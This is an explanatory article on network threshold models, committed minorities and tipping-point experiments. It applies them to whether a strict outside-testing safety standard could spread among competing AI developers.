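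The contagion threshold depends on how the links run as well as on how many there are.

| Network | Neighbours per player | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 1/2 |
| Hierarchy with two subordinates for each player | 3 | 1/3 |
| Square grid, nearest neighbours only | 4 | 1/4 |
| Square grid, diagonal neighbours included | 8 | 3/8 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the strict standard could spread from a finite group along the line, but not through the other three networks. It could also spread on a grid where each player is linked to the 24 others within two steps, counting diagonal steps, because the contagion threshold there is 5/12, or about 0.42.

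### Why the contagion threshold never exceeds one half

Morris also proves that no network of this kind has a contagion threshold above 1/2. The proof uses the number of links between adopters and non-adopters, which is finite at the start because the initial group is finite. If the threshold is above 1/2, each new adopter has more links to earlier adopters than to everyone else. When it adopts, its links to earlier adopters leave the count and its other links join it, so the count falls by at least one. The count cannot fall below zero, so the behaviour stops spreading after a finite number of adoptions.

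The threshold w/(s + w) is at most 1/2 only when s is at least as large as w. So in a very large network, a few adopters can spread the strict standard to everyone only if a strict match is worth at least as much to developers as a weak one. In the stag-hunt version of the example, where a weak developer also earns 2 beside a strict one, the threshold is 2/3, so a few adopters could not spread the standard through a very large network however the links were arranged.

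This limit may not apply to small groups, because the initial adopters may already have enough links to reach everyone. But by the same counting argument, when the threshold is above 1/2, the number of further adoptions cannot exceed the number of links between the initial adopters and the rest. A has two links, so it could bring in at most two others. It actually brings in none, because B needs more than half of its neighbours to be strict.

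### Finding the developers that hold out

*Network Threshold Games*, a paper labeled very preliminary, connects cohesive groups to the k-core, the largest part of a network in which everyone has at least k links to others in that part. One finds it by deleting everyone with fewer than k links, then repeating this on the remaining network until no one left has fewer than k.

In the example, B, C, D, E and F each keep the weak standard as long as at least two of their neighbours do. The developers that hold out against A are therefore the 2-core of the network without A. Removing A leaves B with one link, so B is removed next. That leaves C with only its link to D, so C is removed too. D, E and F still have two links each and remain. Developers are removed in the same order as they adopt in the cascade.

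The k-core is suited to thresholds defined as a fixed number of neighbours, while cohesive groups are suited to thresholds defined as a share of neighbours. The paper shows that the two concepts coincide once the links are rescaled to account for the thresholds.

It also shows that if the only developers that start with the standard are those that prefer it regardless of their neighbours, myopic replies lead to the equilibrium with the fewest adopters. With A committed, that equilibrium has three strict developers, while the one with the most adopters has six. D, E and F stay weak because each waits for the others, though this may change if they can anticipate one another's replies.

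### An extra link can help or block

One might expect a better-connected network to spread a standard further. Whether it does depends on which developers the new link connects. The example has eight pairs of developers without a link. Adding one link at a time, with A still committed, gives these results:

| Added link | Strict developers at the end |
|---|---|
| AD | all six |
| AE or AF | A, B and C |
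| CE or CF | A, B and C |
| BD, BE or BF | A only |

With the link AD, D has four neighbours. Once C has switched, half of them are strict, which is above the threshold of 0.4, so D switches. E and F follow because D is half of each one's neighbours. With the link BD, only one of B's three neighbours, A, is strict. That share is below the threshold, so B stays weak. C also has only 1/3 strict neighbours, so the cascade never starts.

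The timing of a link can reverse its effect. If B and D become linked only after B and C have adopted the strict standard, two of D's four neighbours are strict, so D switches, and E and F follow. B stays strict because two of its three neighbours are strict. A shared evaluator or market that links two groups of companies could therefore help a standard spread once one group has adopted it, but could prevent the first adoptions if the link formed earlier.

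Lelarge (2010), in *Diffusion and Cascading Behavior in Random Networks*, finds a similar ambiguity in large random networks. More links give a behaviour more routes to spread, but they also create players with many neighbours, who need several of them to adopt before they switch. At a threshold of 0.4, a single adopter can persuade only players with one or two neighbours. Lelarge shows that the contagion threshold of these networks is at most 1/3, so at a threshold of 0.4 a few adopters chosen at random would win over only a negligible share of the network.

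The spread also depends on whether a developer's neighbours are linked to one another. In a random network where everyone has eight neighbours, the contagion threshold is 1/8, compared with 3/8 on the grid with eight neighbours. New adopters on the grid often share neighbours, so together they can persuade someone whom neither could persuade alone, while those in the random network mostly have different neighbours. Morris concludes that a behaviour has to spread slowly to spread far, because one that spreads quickly at first reaches people who have few links to each other.

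The leading AI developers may not form either kind of network. If all six developers in the example were linked to one another, each would have five neighbours. A would be only 1/5 of each other developer's neighbours, so nobody would follow it. A second committed developer would raise the share to 2/5, which is just enough for everyone else to adopt. With this threshold, one committed developer can bring in the rest of a fully linked group only if the group has no more than three members.

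### Do the replies ever settle?

The cascade in the example depends on A keeping the strict standard. Suppose A starts with it but then responds myopically like the others, and all six developers decide at once. In the first round, A sees no strict neighbours and returns to the weak standard, while B sees A using the strict standard and switches to it. In the next round, A follows B back to the strict standard while B returns to the weak one. C never sees more than one strict neighbour out of three, so it keeps the weak standard, and A and B keep swapping standards forever.

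Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, prove that when all players in these games repeatedly choose their best replies at the same time, play on any finite network ends in one of two ways. Either each player settles on one action, or the group alternates between two patterns, with some players switching at every step. This holds for any starting point, even if every player has a different threshold. The group reaches one of these outcomes in at most a constant times n² steps, where n is the number of players.

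In their proof, Adam and colleagues turn the simultaneous process into one where players take turns. They place a copy of each player on each side of a new network, where every link runs from one side to the other and the two sides respond to each other in turn. By counting links, they show that this process must settle, leaving each player with one action for even steps and one for odd steps. The group has reached an equilibrium if those two actions are the same for every player, and otherwise it alternates between them.

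Companies don't revise their safety policies on the same day, so the endless alternation probably arises only because the model makes all developers move at once. The order of moves is a more realistic concern. If B decides before A reconsiders, B switches, which gives A a reason to stay, and C then joins them. If A reconsiders first, it gives up the strict standard, and B and C never adopt it. When a developer adopts a standard on trial, the outcome may therefore depend on how long it waits for others.

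Without any committed developer, the example has four equilibria. In two of them, every developer uses the same standard. In the other two, A, B and C use one standard while D, E and F use the other. Larger networks can have far more equilibria. Adam and colleagues show that even a ring of n players can have as many as 2^(n/3), depending on the thresholds. They also prove that counting the equilibria belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient general method.

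### A simulation of firms with a few misfits

*When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) simulates how a digital technology spreads among 1,000 firms over 100 periods. In most experiments, each firm observes about four others. The networks include rings with some links redirected at random, which creates shortcuts between distant firms. Each firm's growth per period varies randomly, averaging 150% with the technology and 15% without it.

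The study compares three ways in which a firm might come to adopt:

- A fixed chance in each period, whatever other firms do.
- Copying common practice, where a firm adopts when enough of its neighbours have adopted.
- Copying success, where a firm looks only at neighbours that are worth more than it is, and adopts when enough of those have adopted.

Almirall and colleagues count a run as a cascade if at least half of the firms adopt, adoption rises from 10% to 50% within 45 periods, and it grows by at least two percentage points in at least one period. With 1% of firms as initial adopters, the rule of copying success produced a cascade in 99% of runs, and the other two rules produced none.

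The misfits are firms with unusually low thresholds, so they need less persuasion than the rest, though they don't start with the technology. To test their effect, Almirall and colleagues raised the other firms' thresholds to keep the average at 0.70. Firms in these runs copied success.

| Thresholds | Runs with a cascade |
|---|---|
| Same for every firm | 20% |
| Slightly lower average | 36% |
| 1% misfits | 38% |
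| 5% misfits | 86% |
| 10% misfits | 96% |
| Wider spread, same average | 99% |

As in Granovetter's crowds, groups with the same average threshold behave very differently. However, these figures come from settings where the outcome was in doubt. The researchers adjusted the number of initial adopters, the number of neighbours and the average threshold until a uniform population was on the edge of producing cascades. In other experiments with 5% misfits and the same proportion of redirected links, the rate was between 49% and 58%, perhaps because the number of initial adopters differed.

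The advantage of misfits also shrinks in a fairer comparison, because changing 5% of firms drastically is a larger intervention than lowering everyone's threshold a little. When Almirall and colleagues matched the total change in thresholds, misfits did slightly better for a small change (40% against 37%), but lowering everyone's threshold did better for a larger one (100% against 74%).

Position in the network had a clearer effect. When initial adopters and misfits were both placed at random, 51% of runs produced a cascade. Putting the misfits at well-connected firms, or at firms that bridge different parts of the network, raised this to 100%.

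Copying common practice, the rule used by Granovetter, Morris and the six-developer example, probably failed because the thresholds were high. With an average threshold of 0.70 and four neighbours, most firms needed at least three neighbours to adopt first. Morris's counting argument suggests that adoption under such conditions soon runs out of links to new firms. The failure is therefore weak evidence against cascades at a threshold of 0.4.

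Copying success was easier partly because a firm with four neighbours has very few that outperform it, so one successful adopter could be enough to make it adopt. When the researchers required at least two successful adopters, cascades disappeared. They reappeared under this stricter rule when firms had 20 or 50 neighbours and there were enough initial adopters, but even the original rule produced no cascades when firms had 100 or more neighbours.

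Almirall and colleagues didn't fit the model to data on real firms or networks, and they assumed the tenfold difference in growth. With low variation in returns, the cascade rate fell to 60% when the technology only tripled growth, to 8% when it doubled growth, and to zero when it raised growth by half. A strict safety standard is unlikely to offer an advantage that large. If outside testing slowed a developer's growth, even temporarily, companies that copied their more successful neighbours would tend to copy the weak standard.

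## How can a few developers that never switch decide the outcome?

A cascade needs a developer that keeps the new, strict standard while nobody else has it. In the six-developer example, A does this, and B and C follow. A developer might keep the standard because it values it highly, or because it has given up the option of leaving. The reason matters only when the weak standard becomes more profitable, because a developer that still has the option of leaving may then switch.

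### Strong preferences and commitments

Suppose a developer gets a private benefit v from the strict standard whatever its neighbours do, perhaps because its staff value outside testing. If it has d neighbours and k of them are strict, its payoff is v + 3k from the strict standard and 2(d − k) from the weak one. The weak standard is most attractive when no neighbour is strict. The payoffs are then v for strict and 2d for weak, so the developer never switches to the weak standard if v is more than 2d.

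- A has two links and needs a v above 4.
- C has three links and needs a v above 6.
- If all six developers were linked to one another, each would need a v above 10.

Well-connected developers are therefore harder to hold to a standard, because they give up more by standing alone.

A developer with a smaller benefit can still switch standards, but it needs only (2d − v)/5 strict neighbours to adopt the strict one. With a v of 5, C would adopt the strict standard after one neighbour did instead of two, though it would still give it up if it had no strict neighbours. D needs a smaller benefit than that. Once C has switched, D earns 4 from the weak standard and 3 + v from the strict one, so it switches if v is above 1, and E and F then follow. A's commitment alone leads only B and C to switch, but a mild preference for the strict standard at D extends the cascade to the whole network.

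A committed developer keeps its standard however much it would gain by switching. Suppose A has a v of 5, and the market grows until a weak match is worth 4 instead of 2. A would get 8 by joining its two neighbours, so it leaves the strict standard, whereas a committed A would stay. Companies can usually rewrite their own policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it made some of its promises depend on what competitors do. A published policy is therefore often closer to a strong preference than to a commitment. A legal duty or an investment that is costly to undo would be closer to a commitment.

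Research on opinions uses the word "zealot" both for people who never change their opinion and for people who favour one opinion without being fully committed to it. The second meaning is the original one, according to *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field. The zealot in Mobilia's *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?* can adopt its neighbours' opinion, but from time to time it returns to its own without being persuaded. Later models mostly use zealots that never change, and so do the calculations below.

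### Where the committed developers are

In the six-developer example, the effect of a commitment depends on who makes it. The other developers start with the weak standard and respond to each other's current choices without anticipating later ones.

| Committed to strict | Committed to weak | Strict at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | None | Its own triangle |
| A and B | None | A, B and C |
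| A, B and C | None | A, B and C |
| A and E | None | All six |
| A and E | F | All except F |
| A and E | B and F | A and E |

Committing both A and B achieves no more than committing A alone, because C would have joined A and B anyway and D still has only one strict neighbour. Even committing A, B and C, half the network, converts nobody else. Committing A and E converts everyone, because each converts the rest of its own triangle. Of the 15 possible pairs, nine have one member in each triangle and convert everyone, while the other six convert only one more developer. A pair chosen at random would therefore convert everyone 60% of the time.

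If F is committed to the weak standard, A and E still bring B, C and D over to the strict one. A brings in B and C as before. D then has two strict neighbours, C and E, and one weak neighbour, F, so it switches too. If the lone opponent is B, C or D instead of F, it keeps the weak standard, but all the others still adopt the strict one.

Two well-placed opponents can block the cascade. If B and F are committed to the weak standard, C's only strict neighbour is A, and D's is E. Each needs two of its three neighbours to be strict, so both stay weak. But if C and D had started with the strict standard, each would have had two strict neighbours and stayed strict. With two committed developers on each side, the outcome therefore depends on which standard C and D start with.

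The strict standard is easier to defend than the weak one. If everyone is strict and one developer then commits to the weak standard, no other developer follows, because a developer switches to the weak standard only when more than 60% of its neighbours use it. This advantage comes only from the payoffs chosen for the example.

### When everyone watches everyone

If all six developers are linked to one another, placement is irrelevant and only the number of committed developers matters.

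| Committed developers | Another developer earns if strict | Earns if weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 |

With two committed developers, the rest are exactly indifferent, so everyone adopts only if indifferent developers switch, as the threshold rule assumes. With three, the uncommitted developers switch regardless of that assumption, even if one or two others are committed to the weak standard and never switch.

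If three developers in this network adopt the strict standard together, they need only a slight preference for it to keep it, rather than a firm commitment. Each has two strict neighbours out of five and would earn the same by staying or leaving. If only two developers are strict, each earns 3 and could earn 8 by leaving, so both need a strong reason to stay.

The fully linked network seems the better model of how frontier developers compete for customers and researchers. In such a network, choosing particular companies can't make up for having too few committed developers. But regulators and evaluators may divide developers into clusters, for example by country, with few links between them. If so, supporters of a strict standard should look for one committed developer in each cluster.

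Unequal influence would change this. Suppose the other developers each give one committed developer g times the weight they give anyone else. In the fully linked group of six, its share of the total weight in each of their decisions is g/(g + 4), which reaches 0.4 when g is about 2.7. A single market leader could therefore tip the other five if they gave it nearly three times the usual weight.

### When members talk instead of counting payoffs

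Other models predict that a much smaller committed group can win. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011) use a binary agreement model, in which a member of the group can hold one opinion, the other, or both. With "strict" and "weak" as the two opinions, each step works as follows:

1. A randomly chosen member speaks to a randomly chosen neighbour.
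2. The speaker voices its opinion, or picks one at random if it holds both.
3. If the listener already holds that opinion, both of them keep it and drop the other.
4. If the listener does not hold it, the listener adds it and now holds both.

Committed members take part in encounters like everyone else but never change their opinion. A member with the weak opinion needs at least two encounters to switch. The first makes it hold both opinions, and the second can make it drop the weak one.

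Let p be the committed share of the group. Among the other members, let x be the share of the whole group that holds only the strict opinion, y the share that holds only the weak one, and m the share that holds both. In a very large, fully linked group, these shares change at the rates

dx/dt = −xy + m² + xm + 1.5pm

dy/dt = −xy + m² + ym − py.

The term py counts weak members who hear the strict opinion from a committed member and then hold both opinions. The factor is 1.5 because a member with both opinions drops the weak one whenever a committed member speaks to it, and half the time when it speaks to a committed member. The remaining terms are symmetric in the two opinions, so only the committed members give the strict opinion an advantage.

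Setting both rates to zero shows where the group can settle. It can always settle with everyone strict. If the weak opinion survives, Xie and colleagues show that its share is z², where z solves

z³ − (2 − p/2)z + 1 + p/2 = 0.

For small p, this equation has two usable solutions. The larger is a stable share of weak members, and the smaller is roughly the tipping point below which the weak opinion collapses.

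| Committed share | Stable share with only the weak opinion | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 38% |
| 5% | 89% | 45% |
| 9.8% | 65% | 65% |
| Above 9.8% | None | None |

As p grows, the two solutions approach each other and meet at a committed share of about 9.8%. Just below this critical share, 65% of the group still holds only the weak opinion, while just above it, nobody does in the end. A campaign could therefore appear to be failing even when its committed share is close to the critical one.

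Below the critical share of committed members, a finite group still reaches agreement eventually, through a chance run of encounters. But the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the group, whereas above the critical share it grows only logarithmically. In simulations of sparse random networks, where each member has only a few neighbours, the critical share is slightly lower.

The figure of about 10% also depends on the model's assumptions. *Opinion Dynamics and Influencing on Random Geometric Graphs* (2014) reports 7.2% for a variant in which only the listener changes its mind. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports 10% to 40% when members differ in how committed they are.

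The critical share means little for a handful of developers, because one in six is already 17% and chance plays a large part in so small a group. In the binary agreement model, one committed developer among six would convert the other five, while in the fully linked threshold model it converts nobody. The models differ because members of the binary agreement model never compare payoffs. Xie and colleagues consider that model suitable when people lose little by changing their opinion, and they leave switching for gain to later work. The model may therefore describe how researchers come to think outside testing is normal, but it is a poor guide to whether their employers will pay for it.

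### Two committed groups

Committed developers may also face committed opponents. *Evolution of opinions on social networks* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2011) extends the same model with a second group committed to the opposing opinion. Neither opinion can then win over everyone, but one can still dominate.

When the two groups are equally large, each a share p of the population, the uncommitted members can settle with either opinion in the lead. The gap between the shares holding only one opinion and only the other is

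√(1 − 6p − p²).

With 10% of the population committed on each side, 66% are uncommitted and hold only the leading opinion, while 4% are uncommitted and hold only the other, a gap of 62 percentage points. With 15% committed on each side, the gap is 28 points. It disappears when the committed share on each side reaches √10 − 3, or about 16.2%, and above that neither opinion leads.

Committed challengers can overturn an established majority once their group is sufficiently larger than the committed group defending it, as long as each group makes up less than 16.2% of the network. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a random network of 200 members with an average of six neighbours each. All uncommitted members started with the same opinion. With 10% committed to each side, the original majority still held after 2,500 time steps. With 12.5% committed to the other opinion and 10% to the original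 one, the majority changed sides within 250 steps.

As opposition grows, the challengers need a larger committed group but a smaller lead over their opponents. The required lead falls from 9.8 percentage points when there is no opposition to zero when the opposition reaches 16.2%. The winning opinion also dominates less when the losing side has more committed members. Once either side exceeds 16.2%, adding committed members produces gradual gains instead of a tipping point.

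Xie and colleagues suggest that their model may apply to industrial standards. They mention William Sellers, whose screw thread design spread in the United States despite competition from the Whitworth standard, partly because he used his connections to persuade manufacturers to adopt it. They also expected carmakers that had invested in one type of electric charger to influence which type prevailed. The carmakers were committed because of the money they had spent, not on principle. A developer that has built its release process around one kind of test may be similarly committed to that test, whether the standard it sets is weak or strict.

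### When developers can move part of the way

A threshold model allows only two choices, so a push that is too small has no effect. In an averaging model, each member holds a position on a scale and moves towards its neighbours, so every push has some effect. One member that never moves can then draw all the others to its position, given enough time.

In the six-developer example, suppose 0 is the weak standard, 1 is the strict one, and positions in between represent partial testing. Developer A stays at 1 and the others start at 0. In each round, every other developer moves to the average of its own position and those of its neighbours.

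| Developer | Position after 10 rounds |
|---|---|
| B | 0.85 |
| C | 0.73 |
| D | 0.39 |
| E and F | 0.28 |

All of them pass 0.9 after about 50 rounds. The cohesive group of D, E and F permanently stops the threshold cascade but only slows this process.

Complete agreement requires that nobody else is even slightly stubborn. Niazi, Özgüler and Yıldız (2017), in *Consensus as a Nash Equilibrium of a Dynamic Game*, study a leader that never moves and followers that respond only to the leader. A follower bears a cost for being far from the leader, for being far from its own starting point and for moving quickly. Let u be the weight it gives to the leader and h the weight it gives to its starting point. With enough time, it ends at

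(h × own starting point + u × leader's position)/(h + u).

The follower reaches the leader's position only if h is zero. One of their simulations uses u = 2 and h = 0.2. With those values, a follower that starts at 0 ends at 0.91 when the leader is at 1. If h and u are equal, the follower ends halfway between its starting point and the leader's position. A company with established procedures and customers who expect quick releases would probably give a lot of weight to its starting point. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) studies people who become more stubborn over time. If developers do too, an early commitment may achieve more than a late one.

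The voter model, in which members take turns copying a randomly chosen neighbour, gives similar results. Each member holds one of two opinions, but the chance that it holds a particular one follows an averaging rule. *Winning Opinion in the Voter Model* (2024) explains that a single stubborn member eventually brings a whole finite group to its opinion, whatever the others thought at first. This may never happen in an infinite population. Mobilia finds that one stubborn member wins over a population on an infinite line or flat grid, but that its influence fades with distance in three or more dimensions.

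A group with stubborn members, or zealots, on both sides never agrees. Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, show that in a fully linked population, opinion on average divides in the same ratio as the zealots. Among 1,000 voters, 120 zealots on one side and 60 on the other produce an average split of two to one. The number of zealots, not their share of the population, determines how far opinion swings around this average, so a few on each side can prevent lasting agreement in a population of any size.

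Starting positions don't affect this long-run average, as *The Effect of Exogenous Inputs and Defiant Agents on Opinion Dynamics* (2012) also reports in its summary of earlier work. The voter model also has no critical share of committed agents. With 12.5% committed to one side and 10% to the other, opinion settles around 56% to 44%, while in the binary agreement model a large majority becomes a small minority.

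Averaging may suit the parts of a standard that developers can adopt by degrees, such as the number of days they give to outside testers, but it does not suit a yes-or-no choice such as whether to let outsiders test at all. Even for the gradual parts, the model assumes that a company wants to be close to its neighbours.

### Safety zealots in an AI race

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) places zealots, developers that never switch, in a model of an AI race. Each developer races separately against each of its neighbours and plays either Safe or Unsafe throughout. Playing Safe costs 1 per round, while playing Unsafe costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast in the paper's main examples. Each round, two neighbours share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speeds, but an Unsafe developer may be found out and earn nothing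 from it that round. The winner receives a prize of 10,000, but a winner that played Unsafe may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

The race has two time regimes. In the early regime, the race takes 100 rounds at Safe speed, so the prize is worth 100 per round and far outweighs the market. In the late regime, the race takes a million rounds, so the prize is worth 0.01 per round and developers care almost entirely about the market.

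The payoff formulas give the following average earnings per round from one link. The chance of being found out is 50% in the early cases and 60% in the late ones.

| Regime and disaster risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early, 50% | 51 | 1.8 | 75.6 | 38.3 |
| Early, 10% | 51 | 1.8 | 136.1 | 68.9 |
| Late, 30% | 1.01 | 2.04 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
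| Late, 10% | 1.01 | 2.04 | 0.88 | 1.16 |

At 50% risk, the early race is a prisoner's dilemma, while at 10% risk both developers do better by racing. In the late cases, a developer earns more by being Safe whether its rival is Safe or Unsafe, partly because it takes the whole market when an Unsafe rival is found out. But at 10% risk, two Unsafe developers earn more than two Safe ones.

Developers in this model do not choose their best reply. Each developer adds up its earnings from all its links. At each step, a random developer compares its total with that of a random neighbour and is more likely to copy the neighbour if the neighbour earned more. Cimpeanu and colleagues simulate this on four kinds of network:

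- A fully linked group of 100 developers.
- A square grid of 1,024 developers, each with four neighbours.
- Two kinds of scale-free network with 1,000 developers and four links each on average, in which most developers have few links and a few, called hubs, have very many. One kind contains many triangles of linked developers, and the other contains few.

Without zealots, the grid behaves almost like the fully linked group. The scale-free networks, especially those with many triangles, produce much more Safe play when the early race is a dilemma.

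Hubs make this possible because they earn so much in total. In the early race at 50% risk, a Safe hub with 40 neighbours, half of them Safe, earns about 1,060. An Unsafe neighbour with four links earns at most 302, so it is likely to copy the hub. If all the hub's Unsafe neighbours do so, its earnings rise to 2,040. An Unsafe hub in the same position earns about 2,280 at first, but only 1,530 once its neighbours copy it, so imitation favours Safe hubs. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, most of the benefit of the scale-free networks disappeared.

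They then turned developers into safety zealots, starting with those that had the most links. When the early race was a dilemma, converting the hubs sharply increased Safe play among the rest. Converting the next best-connected developers added less, and the effect soon levelled off with some developers still playing Unsafe. In the late regime, converting only the largest hub, which was 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone Safe.

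The late result is less remarkable than it sounds, because Safe already had the higher payoff against any rival in the cases shown. Developers that chose their best replies would therefore have adopted it without a zealot. The zealot probably removed an obstacle created by imitation, since an Unsafe hub can look successful merely because it has many links.

The same zealot also does harm in the late race when the disaster risk is only 10%. Two Unsafe developers then earn about 15% more than two Safe ones, and Cimpeanu and colleagues count their faster development as useful innovation. A single safety zealot in the largest hub is usually enough to end that innovation. At low risk, zealots do less harm in the early race, because most other developers keep innovating when only a few hubs are zealots.

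The model counts only the losses of the developer that took the risk. If customers or the public also suffered, this innovation could be harmful at a 10% risk even though the developers preferred it.

In the fully linked group, turning 10% of developers into zealots had very little effect on the rest. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that zealots might matter more if developers imitated success less strictly or sometimes changed strategy at random. The result for the fully linked group is probably the more relevant one for a few frontier developers that all compete with one another, since none of them has far more rivals than the others.

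### The cost of holding out

In all of these models, a zealot keeps its influence however little it earns. In the early race at 50% risk, a Safe zealot surrounded by Unsafe rivals earns 1.8 per link, less than 5% of what it would earn by switching to Unsafe, yet it keeps all its links and stays in the race. A real company in this position would lose customers, staff and investors, and its rivals would have less reason to follow it.

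How much this matters depends on how soon another developer follows. In the original six-developer example, A gives up 4 per period while it is the only one using the strict standard. Once B switches, A earns 3 from the strict standard and would earn only 2 from the weak one, so it would stay with the strict standard even without a commitment. In the fully linked group, a single committed developer gives up 10 per period and may never gain a follower.

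A leader that loses customers could also lose its ability to tip the others. In that group, a market leader with three times the weight of any other developer can tip the rest. If its weight falls to twice that of the others before they respond, its share drops from 43% to 33%, which is below the threshold, and they no longer follow even if it stays committed. A commitment is therefore most useful when rivals can respond before the leader has lost much of its market.

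In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, winners tended to play Unsafe more often than losers did. The rules make this likely because Unsafe is faster, but a developer required to delay its release would face the same disadvantage.

Cimpeanu and colleagues found that giving the zealots extra income from outside increased Safe play only slightly, even when their payoffs were so large that any neighbour making the comparison would copy them. No company in the model ever fails, so it cannot be used to test the most obvious use of such money, which is to keep a careful company in business.

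The model also leaves out conditional strategies, such as playing Safe only as long as a rival does. Cimpeanu and colleagues expect that these could stop zealots from harming innovation in the late race. A developer using such a strategy could also keep a strict standard for a limited time and continue only if others joined, instead of having to commit permanently or give up the standard.

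## How large must the committed group be?

The critical share of committed developers varies widely between models. It is about 10% when members pick up opinions from one another, but 40% in a very large, fully linked group with the payoffs of the six-developer example. Experiments can test such figures by giving groups different numbers of members who never switch. The best-known experiment found a critical share of about 25%, but that figure depends heavily on the experiment's design.

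### A naming game with people who never switch

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group played a naming game, in which members had to agree on a name for a photograph of a face. In every round, members met in random pairs and both typed a name. Each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's answer and did not know how large the group was.

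Every group soon settled on one name. Confederates secretly working for the researchers then began using a different name and never switched from it.

In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and on average only 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25% to 31%, and a majority of ordinary members adopted the new name every time. At 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of them adopted it, and at 31% all of them did. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate changed the outcome from failure to success.

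The largest committed share that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, with nothing tested in between. The experiment is good evidence that a tipping point exists in this game but, with only ten groups, weaker evidence about exactly where it is.

### Why a quarter was enough

Players earned the same amount whichever name they agreed on, so a player who could see the whole group would follow the majority, and the confederates would have had to make up about half the group. But players met only one partner at a time. Centola and colleagues assume that each player uses the name they heard most often in their last 12 interactions, a rule that correctly predicted about 80% of choices.

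Let c be the committed share and x the share of the whole group using the new name. A very large group settles where

x = c + (1 − c) × P(x).

Here P(x) is the chance that most of the last 12 names a player heard were the new one, counting a tie as half. With 20% committed, the group can settle at x ≈ 21%, so almost nobody converts. As c rises, more players hear the new name often enough to switch, and others then hear it more often. At c ≈ 24.2%, the low solution disappears and everyone ends up using the new name. Centola and colleagues found the same value in simulations.

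In the equation, the critical share also depends on payoffs. If the new convention has a payoff of 3 and the old one 2, as in the six-developer example, a player switches after hearing the new one in at least five of the last 12 interactions, and the critical share falls to about 14%. This is much lower than the 40% in the fully linked threshold model because players respond to a small sample of the group, which sometimes overstates how popular the new convention is.

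### When the first to switch pay the most

In the naming game, nobody gained from one name winning rather than the other. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied groups in which everyone would benefit from a change but the first to switch suffered large losses. The 1,020 participants, students in San Diego, formed 54 groups, mostly of 20.

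In each period, group members were paired at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but one by one their payoffs changed until everyone earned more from green. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty, which grew with the number of group members who had chosen the other colour. There were no confederates, so any change had to start with ordinary members.

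Let b be the extra payoff from the preferred colour, p the largest possible penalty and q the share of people choosing green. If the penalty is proportional to the share choosing the other colour, someone who chooses green expects to lose p(1 − q)², and someone who chooses blue expects to lose pq². For a person who prefers green, it is the better choice when b is at least the difference, p(1 − 2q), or

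q ≥ 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p.

Andreoni and colleagues varied b and p to produce different thresholds. In one version, the members set the penalty themselves.

| Threshold | Groups that changed to green |
|---|---|
| 23% | 5 of 6 |
| 30% | 6 of 6 |
| 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Set by members, 40% on average | 1 of 6 |

In their model, some people may switch early because they expect this to hasten the change. The model predicts that groups will change if the threshold is below about 35% and usually won't if it is higher. This was correct for 23 of the 24 groups, although few of them had thresholds close to 35%, where prediction is hardest. The six-developer example has a threshold of 40%, so a large group with similar incentives would probably keep the weak standard unless some members were committed or several switched together.

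Payoffs and polling both influenced whether groups changed. With the threshold still at 43%, five of six groups changed after a poll in which members could say which colour they preferred. Most members who started a change would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even when the change succeeded.

### When labels prevent tipping

A group can also fail to tip even when the payoffs favour switching. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, ran sessions of 12 people around the 2020 US presidential election, each with only Democrats or only Republicans. Once a session settled on one of two options, the researchers changed the payoffs of some randomly chosen members so that the other option was better for them whatever their partner did. The rest still earned the most by matching their partners.

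When the options were labelled @ and #, the change spread well beyond the members with new payoffs, reaching 69% of the maximum possible spread on average. There was no evidence that it spread when the labels were partisan images, even though the payoffs were the same. Those groups remained divided and kept losing money through mismatches.

Companies might similarly resist a safety standard that they associate with a rival or with another country's government. If so, the number of committed developers would matter less than who they were. But the experiment used strong political loyalties, and companies may care more about money.

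### Why estimates run from 0.3% to 40%

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates ranging from 0.3% for some linguistic, political and social changes to 30–40% for women in leadership positions. Much of this range comes from differences in what researchers studied. Centola and colleagues explored several of these differences in *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) by changing one feature of their simulation at a time.

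| Simulation | Critical share |
|---|---|
| Players remember 12 interactions | 24% |
| Players remember 4 interactions | just over 10% |
| Players remember 100 interactions | 40% |
| New convention pays twice as much as the old | under 10% |
| Each player has only ten neighbours | slightly lower, but above 20% |

A longer memory protects the old convention because players need more contrary evidence before they switch. The rule ordinary members use to decide whether to switch also matters, since it is the only difference between the simulation and the binary agreement model, which gives a threshold of about 10%.

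The time allowed also affects the result. In a simulated group of 1,000, even when half the members were committed, they had not converted everyone after 20 rounds. After 45 rounds, the average length of the experiment, groups with 25% to 30% committed sometimes still fell short, though nearly all of them had succeeded by round 100. A short study may therefore count a minority as failing when it would have succeeded later.

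Studies also differ in whom they count. In the naming game, the committed group consisted of confederates who never switched. The threshold of Andreoni and colleagues is the share of people who must already have switched, for whatever reason, before switching starts to pay for everyone else. In *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, the researchers set the critical mass as a rule of the game and vary it. Estimates for women in leadership count the members of a group, who may not all be committed to change.

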